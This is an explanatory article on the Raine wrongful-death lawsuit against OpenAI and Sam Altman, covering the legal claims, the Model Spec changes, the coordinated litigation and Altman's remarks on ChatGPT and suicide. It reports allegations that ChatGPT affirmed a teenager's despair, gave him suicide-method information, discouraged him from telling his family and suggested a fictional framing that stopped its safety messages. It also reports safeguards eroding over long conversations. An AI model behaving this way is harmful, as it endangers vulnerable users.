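# Sam Altman as a defendant in Raine v. OpenAI, and his public remarks on ChatGPT and suicide

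## The Raine lawsuit and where it stands

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit over the chatbot ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it on August 26, 2025, a little over four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they accuse of rushing the underlying model to market. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Many more have followed, and the Raines' case is still in pretrial after more than a year.

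Adam lived in Orange County, California, with his parents and three siblings. He played basketball and thought about becoming a doctor. In September 2024 he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork, and by late autumn he was also writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, then about suicide. By March 2025, his parents say, he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. He died on April 11, 2025, and his parents later found the conversations on his devices. They allege in Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT's replies affirmed his despair, gave him information about ways to end his life and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The version he used ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

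### Defendants, claims and remedies

The Raines are suing three OpenAI entities: the nonprofit parent (OpenAI, Inc.), the subsidiary that built and sold ChatGPT (OpenAI OpCo) and the one that owns the technology (OpenAI Holdings). Altman is the only individual they name. They are also suing up to ten employees and ten investors under the placeholder "John Doe", alleging that these people cut safety testing short or pressed for an early launch. The Raines promise to add the names once they learn them.

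The Raines bring seven causes of action:

- **Strict product liability, design defect.** ChatGPT's design was dangerous. Strict liability means liability for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless.
- **Strict product liability, failure to warn.** OpenAI sold the product without adequate warning of its dangers, again with no need to prove carelessness.
- **Negligence, design defect.** A reasonably careful company would have designed it differently.
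- **Negligence, failure to warn.** A reasonably careful company would have warned users and parents.
- **Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).** This statute bars unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.
- **Wrongful death.** This is the parents' own claim, for what they lost.
- **Survival action.** This is the claim Adam could have brought had he lived, which his parents now bring in his place.

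The Raines want damages, including funeral costs and the financial support Adam would have given them as an adult. They also want an injunction requiring OpenAI to put safeguards in place for minors and other vulnerable users.

### The amended complaint and the Model Spec

On October 22, 2025, the Raines filed a revised complaint, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. It kept the same defendants and seven causes of action but changed the account of OpenAI's state of mind. The original complaint mostly alleged reckless indifference, claiming that OpenAI launched GPT-4o knowing that its emotionally engaging features would endanger minors. The amended complaint adds intentional misconduct, alleging that OpenAI deliberately removed existing suicide safeguards to keep users talking.

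In August, the Raines' lawyers described the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". In October they deleted those words and made the document central to their accusation. The change put more emphasis on deliberate conduct, although the original complaint had already referred to "deliberate design choices". This matters for damages as well as blame, because a California jury can award punitive damages only on clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. A decision to remove a safeguard comes closer to that standard than a hurried test does.

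According to the Raines, OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". By their account, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o. Under the Model Spec, the assistant was to give distressed users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI revised the document on February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death. The Raines say that this revision moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations", under which the assistant should "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

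Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's wording at some length, so the accusation can be checked against the text, which supports part of it. Both versions include the instruction to stay in the conversation, and the wording became stricter, from "should not change or quit" in 2024 to "should never" in 2025. The 2025 list of disallowed content does not include self-harm.

The claim about the older rule looks weaker. The 2022 guidelines called for refusal when a user requested "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not requesting such content, so the rule as written doesn't obviously forbid an answer. OpenAI also kept its ban on harmful help. The Raines' lawyers acknowledge that both versions of the Model Spec told the assistant not to encourage or enable self-harm, and they write that the 2024 version "commanded ChatGPT to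 refuse self-harm requests". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI abolished the refusal rule, unless one separates requests for dangerous information from talk about feelings. The lawyers' excerpts don't show what the February 2025 "removal" took out, because they include the lists from 2022 and 2025 but no May 2024 list with self-harm on it.

If that reading is right, OpenAI mainly changed how ChatGPT should handle conversation with a distressed user, while help with self-harm remained prohibited throughout. That weakens the claim that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard. But it helps the simpler design-defect claim, because the worst replies the Raines allege would then be failures by ChatGPT to follow OpenAI's own rules.

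The lawyers also cite timing, saying that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold rise in messages containing self-harm language. This fits their theory, but his distress was deepening over the same months and would probably have increased his use under either version of the Model Spec. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so the Raines would also need to show that OpenAI retrained or reconfigured GPT-4o to match the February wording.

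The Raines want OpenAI to restore the flat refusal. The clinicians' open letter of September 17, 2025, which the Raines cite, instead recommends that ChatGPT state that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. Neither a bare "I can't answer that" nor an open-ended conversation hands the person over to human help in this way.

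### OpenAI's answer on causation

OpenAI filed its answer in late November 2025. The company called Adam's death devastating and denied that ChatGPT caused it. Its lawyers wrote that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had obtained information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and one website. They said ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", and that he got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a fictional character. They also wrote that he had told ChatGPT that people in his life ignored him when he reached out to them, and that he had broken the terms of use, which forbid using the service for suicide or self-harm.

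Neither side seems to dispute Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. The Raines' own amended complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that they went back to about the age of 11. This history makes the Raines' case harder to prove but doesn't end it, because California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be more than one such factor.

Both sides may well be right about the numbers on referrals. The Raines' lawyers accept that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but they complain that it then kept discussing suicide. They count 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages and 213 in Adam's. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded part of the general point in a post saying that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Edelson PC also cites the safety report that OpenAI published with its next model, GPT-5.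 In that report, GPT-4o passed a test on self-harm instructions every time when testers asked single questions, and 73.5 percent of the time over several turns of conversation. Even so, the Raines now call this explanation a distraction, which is understandable because it suggests that the safeguards malfunctioned, while their amended case is about a choice OpenAI made.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, responded to the point about the terms of use by saying that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. His reply suggests a legal argument that the misuse was foreseeable. A maker can generally escape liability for misuse of its product only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, and OpenAI had written detailed instructions for handling users who bring up suicide. OpenAI's claim that Adam evaded the warnings is harder to judge without the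 full chats. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and regarded the chatbot as his "primary lifeline", and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. They argue that a system with that much context should not have taken an innocent explanation at face value, and that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted text.

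OpenAI has also searched for other causes during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. It asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable".

### The coordinated proceeding

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs asked California's court administration to assign their cases and the Raines' to a single judge. They argued that the cases involved the same product and defendants, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently. One of the groups behind the request, the Tech Justice Law Project, had worked on the Raines' original complaint but not on the amended one. All eight cases name Altman as a defendant. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)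 lists five of the eight as concerning deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48.

OpenAI and Altman supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. Edelson PC brought both cases. The Raines stood to lose from the request because theirs was the oldest case and OpenAI had already answered it, while some of the others were only weeks old.

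Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the petition on January 30, 2026 and granted coordination of twelve cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen, probably because Murphy left one out for lack of proper notice. He stayed the coordinated cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, the parties had to keep discussing outstanding evidence requests in good faith, but they could not file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the pleadings. The order made OpenAI and Altman's own motion for a stay, scheduled for February 19, unnecessary.

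The Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, then approved the arrangement for an initial ten actions, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). The cases are now coordinated in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In August 2026 Judge Ethan P. Schulman, who now presides over them, approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

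The biggest unresolved legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", and product liability law covers products. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) suggests this question could decide the case. That slightly overstates its importance, because a ruling for OpenAI would defeat the two strict-liability claims but the Raines could still argue that the company was negligent. They can also point to a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, in which the court let product claims proceed because they concerned specific design features. OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, or argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output. National Law Review considered the Section 230 defence unlikely to succeed and the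 First Amendment defence harder to predict.

Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits are separate from the California proceeding. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. As of December 5, 2026, no ruling on the pleadings or discovery, trial date, or settlement has turned up in the Raines' case.

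## Why the complaint names Altman personally

A chief executive isn't liable for a company's wrongs just because he runs it, so the claims against Altman depend on what he did himself in the spring of 2024. In paragraph 18 of the original complaint, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project allege that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and that he "knowingly accelerated GPT-4o's public launch while deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". In paragraph 21 they say they named him because he "personally directed the reckless strategy of prioritizing a rushed market release".

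The supporting facts come later in the complaint, and they are thinner than this wording suggests. At this stage, plaintiffs only have to state facts that would make the defendant liable if true, not prove them. The Raines' lawyers plead everything outside the parents' own experience "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't know it first-hand. So far, only some of these allegations have independent support.

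### The alleged launch sequence

The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. Both dates are public record. The lawyers give no source for the original schedule or for the claim that Altman changed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives wanted to get ahead of Google's developer conference. This supports the alleged motive, but the Journal attributed it to the executives as a group.

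The lawyers write that the new date forced OpenAI to compress months of planned safety evaluation into one week, "according to reports". Much of this comes from a July 2024 Washington Post article, in which three people said safety staff had felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The Post also reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One unnamed source said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The Raines' lawyers quote this remark in paragraph 94. It supports the claim that OpenAI fitted its testing to the launch date, but the speaker did not mention Altman.

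In the same article, a member of the preparedness team, which tests new models for catastrophic risks, told the Post that one week had been enough to complete the tests. That favours OpenAI, but the lawyers leave it out and quote only the same person's description of the timing as "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". A bigger difficulty for the Raines is that the team was testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and models acting on their own. A longer round of those tests wouldn't obviously have shown how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager over several months.

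In the allegation that matters most for Altman, a single sentence, the lawyers claim that he "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The lawyers cite no witness, email or news report for this. The launch-party remark comes straight afterwards and could be mistaken for the source, but the speaker refers only to "they". The lawyers may have a witness they chose not to reveal. Without one, the rest of the sequence shows that OpenAI was in a hurry but is little evidence of who refused the extra time.

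Finally, the lawyers write that the launch of GPT-4o "triggered" the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of much more powerful future AI, followed within days. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so the launch may have had little to do with his leaving. Leike did say publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, but he was describing priorities over a long period. The lawyers also quote William Saunders, a research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He had left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he can describe the company's habits but not the final testing of GPT-4o.

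Before making these allegations, the complaint recounts events from 2023. It cites the board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid" and former director Helen Toner's later accusation that he had lied to the board. It also claims that he released ChatGPT Enterprise that November despite warnings from the safety team, but OpenAI launched that product in August. The board's grievances might help show what Altman knew about safety worries inside the company. But California's evidence rules generally prevent a party from using someone's past behavior to argue that he acted the same way again, so a jury might hear little of this.

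### OpenAI's defence of its testing

In July 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company hadn't cut corners on safety, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to the GPT-4o system card, the safety report OpenAI published the next month, more than 100 outside red teamers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a safety review lasting only seven days. It also means that some red teaming took place after the model's public release, although OpenAI held back certain features, including the new voice mode, until later.

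In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI was more specific about mental health, stating that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. If OpenAI can document this, the allegation of reckless haste becomes much harder to prove. But much would depend on the kind of test, because GPT-4o's self-harm score fell sharply when testers held conversations of several turns. A large set of single questions could have been thorough and still have missed the problem.

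Edelson replied that OpenAI was ignoring "how GPT-4o was rushed to market without full testing". On the day it filed its answer, OpenAI published a statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which discussed Adam's circumstances and the handling of private evidence but did not mention Altman or GPT-4o's launch.

### When an officer is personally liable

Under California's personal participation rule, company officers and directors are liable for wrongs they directed or took part in. The leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1986. Frances T. owned a unit in a Los Angeles condominium complex with a crime problem, and she had put up extra outdoor lights. The board ordered her to remove them. On the first night she cut the power to comply, an intruder attacked her in her home. She sued the owners'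 association and its directors, and the court allowed her negligence claim against the directors to proceed.

The court said a director may be personally liable if he authorised, directed or took part in the harmful conduct, or if he knew or should have known that something under his control could injure people and negligently failed to act. In both cases, the plaintiff must show that a reasonably prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

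The Raines' lawyers follow the first route closely, using words such as "directed" and "personally participated". The second might suit them better, because Altman remained in charge for the eleven months between GPT-4o's launch and Adam's death. If he learned in that time how the model behaved with distressed users and did nothing, the Raines wouldn't need to prove who chose the launch date. But nearly all their specific allegations about his conduct before Adam's death concern the launch or the year before it.

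Negligence applies fairly naturally to an individual, because the question is whether he was careless. Strict product liability is harder to apply to a chief executive, who sells nothing in his own name. California courts developed it for businesses that make and sell products, partly because a business can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. But they sometimes extend it to defendants outside the usual chain of sale. In *Bay Summit Community Association v. Shell Oil* (1996), the Court of Appeal looked for a direct financial benefit from the sale, a role necessary to bringing the product to market, and substantial influence over its manufacture or distribution.

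If the allegations are true, Altman probably meets the second and third conditions. The first is doubtful because he told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The Raines' lawyers try to address this by alleging in both strict-liability counts that he "personally participated in designing, manufacturing, distributing, selling" GPT-4o. It is still unclear whether a court would treat an officer as a manufacturer or seller.

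Six of the seven causes of action name Altman. The Raines bring the seventh, under the Unfair Competition Law, only against the OpenAI companies. Their demands for changes to ChatGPT, such as age verification and automatically ending conversations about self-harm, belong to that claim, so they seek only money from Altman himself. They want him and the companies held jointly and severally liable, which would let them collect the full amount from any one defendant, although California limits this rule for non-economic losses such as grief.

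### From the launch to Adam's death

Proof that Altman rushed GPT-4o would only be a start. To connect that decision to a death eleven months later, the Raines have to establish roughly the following:

1. Altman brought the launch forward and refused the testers more time, and a careful executive would not have done so.
2. With more time, OpenAI would have found that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations about suicide.
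3. OpenAI would then have fixed the fault or held the model back.
4. The fix would still have worked in the versions that Adam used in early 2025.
5. The missing fix was a substantial factor in his death.

The second step looks weakest. The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI tested how GPT-4o handled self-harm almost entirely with single questions, on which it scored perfectly. Two more months of the same testing would presumably have produced the same result. The lawyers therefore need to show that OpenAI chose such a limited test because it was in a hurry. That's plausible, since long conversations take more time to run and grade, but the lawyers don't argue it directly.

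The fourth step is also hard. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after the launch, including in January and March 2025, so Adam's last conversations were with a somewhat different model from the one Altman allegedly rushed out. The earlier launch date probably made no difference by itself, because by the lawyers' own account OpenAI would have released GPT-4o later in 2024 anyway, and Adam first wrote to it about suicide towards the end of that year. The Raines therefore have to argue that the lost testing made the difference.

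In the amended complaint, Edelson PC kept the paragraph on Altman's own conduct, now paragraph 22, and the launch sequence word for word. But the new theory rests on OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec, the second of which came only two months before Adam's death. The causal chain is therefore much shorter, with a weaker connection to Altman. In the paragraphs on the Model Spec, the lawyers attribute the changes to OpenAI and don't allege that he ordered or approved them. Their closest allegation is the general statement that he directed ChatGPT's "safety policies".

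### What naming him adds

If Altman refused his safety staff more time, he made the decision at the centre of the original case, and there is no obvious reason why only his company should answer for it. Suing him also has practical advantages. The Raines could call him as a witness anyway, because California lets a party summon the officers of a company it is suing. But senior executives often resist depositions by arguing that they have no special knowledge and that junior staff can answer instead. The Court of Appeal accepted that argument in *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992), though Altman would find it harder to make because he allegedly overruled his safety staff. As a defendant, he can also be sent written questions and requests for admission, which can go only to parties and require answers under oath, so he can be made to state whether anyone asked him for more time.

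Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman shows some of what such evidence can reveal. Musk lost, but both men testified under oath at the trial. In PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the reporter Gerrit De Vynck said the trial had produced a lot of information about how OpenAI operates, including details of Altman's personal investments.

Altman's conduct also matters for punitive damages against OpenAI. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified it. Proof that Altman knowingly bypassed safety checks would therefore expose OpenAI to such damages, but the Raines could use that proof without suing him.

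A large part of the case against naming Altman is that the Raines may not need him as a defendant. OpenAI can presumably pay any likely judgment, and the Raines can win against the company without winning against him. Naming him also gives the defence something extra to attack, because he can ask the court to drop him for lack of specific facts. In February 2025, for example, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed trademark claims against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but allowed the claim against the company to continue, according to Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed* (2025). Trademark and wrongful death claims are very different, so that ruling is weak evidence of how the Raines will fare.

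His name also attracts press coverage, which may help the family push for changes or a settlement but lets OpenAI's lawyers suggest that he was named for that purpose. The family didn't need to name him to keep the case out of federal court, a common reason for adding a local individual, because the Raines and OpenAI are both based in California. Naming Altman seems reasonable for the negligence claims if the lawyers have evidence to support the word "overruled", but it probably adds little to the strict liability claims.

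Altman has so far defended the case together with OpenAI. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, lists him as a party to the company's general denial, an answer that disputes every allegation. As of December 5, 2026, no separate motion, ruling or deposition on his personal liability in the Raines' case is publicly known.

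The closest ruling came in a federal suit for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Suzanne Adams's son. OpenAI, Altman and other defendants argued that the court should dismiss the suit because of a parallel state case. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether Altman was personally at fault.

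### Later suits against Altman

Some of the lawyers behind the later suits had sued AI founders before. In October 2024 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project brought a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The two groups mentioned that case in the coordination papers now before San Francisco Superior Court. They also listed Altman there among the defendants who "designed and developed" ChatGPT, a broader accusation than rushing one launch.

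Private plaintiffs in 2026 have kept Altman as a defendant while adding new legal claims. The Raines' firm filed *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in April for another client. Its first claim is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. That claim depends on what OpenAI knew about a particular user, which a chief executive would rarely know himself. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. This claim could fit the case against Altman better, since it might cover decisions about safeguards made long after May 2024.

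These plaintiffs could also use evidence that the Raines didn't have in August 2025. That October, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining other executives. The memo could damage Altman's credibility as a witness, but Sutskever wrote it months before the GPT-4o launch, so it can't show who refused the testers more time.

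Two states have also sued Altman. The Florida Attorney General sued him and five OpenAI entities on June 1, 2026, partly under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. Texas followed in October, alleging that OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws with a chatbot that "often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children", in the words of Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

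Altman's personal liability may be easier to prove in these suits than in the Raines' case. A state suing over deceptive practices doesn't have to show that a decision about testing caused a particular death. Florida courts have held individuals liable in such suits when they knew of a deceptive practice and had the authority to control it. A chief executive's knowledge and authority are much easier to prove than a personal order to overrule the safety staff.

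## September 2025: the Carlson interview and the teen safety post

Altman first spoke publicly about the Raines' case in an interview with the commentator Tucker Carlson on September 10, 2025, 15 days after they sued him. He thought aloud about when OpenAI should override a user's privacy or freedom. On September 16, the day Adam's father testified before a Senate subcommittee, Altman published a policy on teenagers under his own name. In it, he committed to some of the ideas from the interview, but mostly for users under 18.

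### The interview

Carlson asked Altman how he thought the death behind the lawsuit had happened. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Altman called it "a huge tragedy" and said that ChatGPT at the time would repeatedly tell suicidal users to call a hotline but would not alert the authorities. He didn't say whether the model had done anything wrong in Adam's conversations.

Altman said it would be "very reasonable" for OpenAI to start calling the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company can't reach the parents. He added that experts disagreed, that this wasn't yet OpenAI's final position and that user privacy mattered too. Roytburg (2025) reported the same proposal and caveat in *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*.

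Altman also acknowledged that ChatGPT would refuse a direct request for dangerous information but might answer a user who claimed to be writing a story or doing medical research. He thought OpenAI should "take away some freedom" in such cases from underage users, and maybe from anyone it believed to be in a fragile state.

Altman was much less sure about adults with a terminal illness. Where assisted dying is legal, he could imagine ChatGPT telling them it was an option, without advocating it. He said he was "thinking on the spot" and might change his mind. He also said that ChatGPT shouldn't be for or against things, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer that "of course" its official position is that suicide is bad. Carlson objected that countries with legal assisted dying end up offering it to people who are poor or depressed. Altman called Carlson's blanket opposition coherent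 and said he wanted more than a couple of minutes to think about it. He didn't return to the question in his post.

Altman's most useful remark for the lawsuit may be about who decides how ChatGPT behaves. When Carlson asked who had made the moral choices in the Model Spec, Altman replied that "the person you should hold accountable for those calls is me", since he or the board could overrule those choices. The remark would help the Raines argue that he negligently failed to act, because he said himself that he had the power to stop the changes they complain of. It doesn't show that he approved those changes.

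### The 1,500-a-week estimate

When Carlson pressed him on what he worried about, Altman roughly estimated that perhaps 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still end their lives. He based this on about 15,000 people worldwide dying by suicide each week and about 10 percent of the world talking to ChatGPT. "They probably talked about it," he said. "We probably didn't save their lives." He added that ChatGPT could maybe have given better advice or been more proactive.

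Both inputs are reasonable. Roytburg cites World Health Organization data showing about 720,000 suicides a year, or roughly 13,850 a week, which would lower the result to about 1,385. The 10 percent figure is consistent with a July 2025 JPMorgan Chase report, cited in The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*, that put ChatGPT's users at around 800 million.

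The assumptions are less certain. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. Users are probably younger than the average adult, and suicide rates in most countries are highest among older people, so the true number could be lower. It could also be higher, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Altman also assumed that all 1,500 had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but offered no evidence for this. If only a third had, the figure would be 500.

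Altman arrived at 1,500 by applying the world's ordinary suicide rate to ChatGPT's users, which amounts to assuming that ChatGPT makes no difference either way. The same calculation would give 1,500 for any service that a tenth of the world uses. The figure is not an estimate of deaths that ChatGPT caused, or a count of conversations that OpenAI had observed. The company first published figures on those conversations in October 2025.

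### The September 16 post

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Altman sets out three principles that he admits conflict. The first is privacy. He wants conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, although automated systems would still look for serious misuse and staff might review the most serious cases. The second is freedom, which he sums up as treating "our adult users like adults". The third is protecting teenagers. He puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, but doesn't rank privacy against freedom for adults.

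| | Adults | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious talk | Little by default, but available on request | Refused even on request |
| Suicide in fiction | Help with a story that depicts a suicide | No discussion of suicide or self-harm, even for creative writing |
| Suicidal thoughts | Possible human review of threats to life, with no promise to contact anyone | OpenAI tries to contact the parents and, if it can't, contacts the authorities in case of imminent harm |

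All of this depends on knowing who is under 18. Altman promised age prediction, a system that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. When in doubt, OpenAI would "play it safe" and apply the under-18 rules. In some cases or countries it might also ask for an ID, which he called a worthwhile privacy compromise for adults.

The post doesn't mention the fragile adults Altman had discussed with Carlson. By default, ChatGPT shouldn't give adults instructions for suicide, but an 18-year-old in Adam Raine's state of mind would otherwise get the adult rules, including the one that lets ChatGPT help write a story depicting suicide.

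### The fiction rule and Adam's conversations

OpenAI later claimed that Adam evaded its warnings by saying he was building a character. Under the rule for minors, that shouldn't work, because ChatGPT isn't supposed to discuss suicide with a teenager even for a story. If OpenAI had applied the rule in early 2025 and recognised Adam as a minor, it would have blocked the workaround that the company now blames him for using.

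Altman says ChatGPT should by default refuse to give adults instructions for suicide, but should help them write a story that depicts one. A writer and a suicidal person can ask for the same realistic detail in the same words, and the rule doesn't explain how ChatGPT should tell them apart.

The family also disputes that claiming a creative purpose was Adam's idea. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Matthew Raine said that ChatGPT had first asked whether his son's question was for writing or world-building. By his account, Adam followed that suggestion and the safety messages stopped. If the full chats confirm this, OpenAI will find it much harder to describe the exchange as a teenager bypassing a safeguard.

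### The family's response

Jay Edelson had already demanded in early September that Altman either vouch for ChatGPT's safety or take it off the market. In his *Written Testimony* (2025) to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, Matthew Raine similarly asked OpenAI and Altman to either guarantee to families that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o that day.

Much of Raine's testimony replied to Altman. He quoted the remarks to Carlson and answered that "probably", "could have" and "maybe" weren't good enough. He also recalled that on the day Adam died, Altman had given a talk in favour of releasing AI systems and getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "low stakes for who?" Altman was probably comparing current systems with more powerful future ones, a common argument for gradual release. That comparison concerns society as a whole, while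 Raine was asking about individual users.

Raine read too much into the 1,500 figure when he told the senators that OpenAI and Altman "know who these people are". The figure comes from world statistics and doesn't identify anyone. The messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged in his son's account were better evidence. Raine said the company neither called the parents nor told the authorities in such cases, and Altman had told Carlson much the same about the authorities.

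Two days after the hearing, Republican Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman demanding documents on the risks to children, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). In his written answers that October, Raine asked Congress to call Altman to testify. He also said ChatGPT shouldn't discuss self-harm with minors at all, which went further than Altman's post.

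### Privacy objections and youth-safety experts

Vaishnavi J, a youth-safety consultant and former head of youth policy at Meta, credited OpenAI with being candid about the trade-offs. But in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), she doubted that safety and privacy have to conflict as much as Altman suggested. Predicting age means analyzing people's behavior, which she thought came close to surveillance. But collecting less data could make the predictions worse and let younger teenagers through. She pointed to alternatives that would expose less information, such as estimating age on the user's device.

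She also worried about how a refusal feels to a teenager. In her firm's tests, teenagers judged from the tone of a refusal whether the system was safe to confide in. A lonely teenager who gets a flat refusal may feel dismissed and look for comfort somewhere riskier. This is a good argument against Raine's position and against a literal reading of Altman's rule for minors.

Alerts to parents also raise a privacy problem for the teenager. OpenAI says it shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teen, but even a short message could be dangerous if a parent is abusive. Altman didn't discuss that possibility in his post. Suicide-prevention experts wrote in a letter that the most acute crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours and that human contact in that window can prevent deaths. This favours alerts, but only if they are sent quickly. The press report *Critics slam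 OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* quotes the letter alongside complaints from adult users, who used Altman's own slogan to criticise him.

### Parental controls and alerts since then

OpenAI had promised parental controls by the end of September and released them on September 29. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager must first agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours and turn off features such as memory and voice. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone alert.

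The commitment to contact the authorities weakened almost at once. Altman wrote that OpenAI "will" contact them in case of imminent harm if it can't reach the parents. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that it "may" involve law enforcement. Two weeks later it was still working out the process. In its main teen-safety announcements of January, July and August 2026, OpenAI described alerts to parents but didn't mention the police.

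The promise to contact parents was also narrower than it sounded, because alerts go only to parents who have linked their accounts. The Raines thought their son was using a study tool, so they might never have linked theirs. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, had advised OpenAI on the controls. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, later wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

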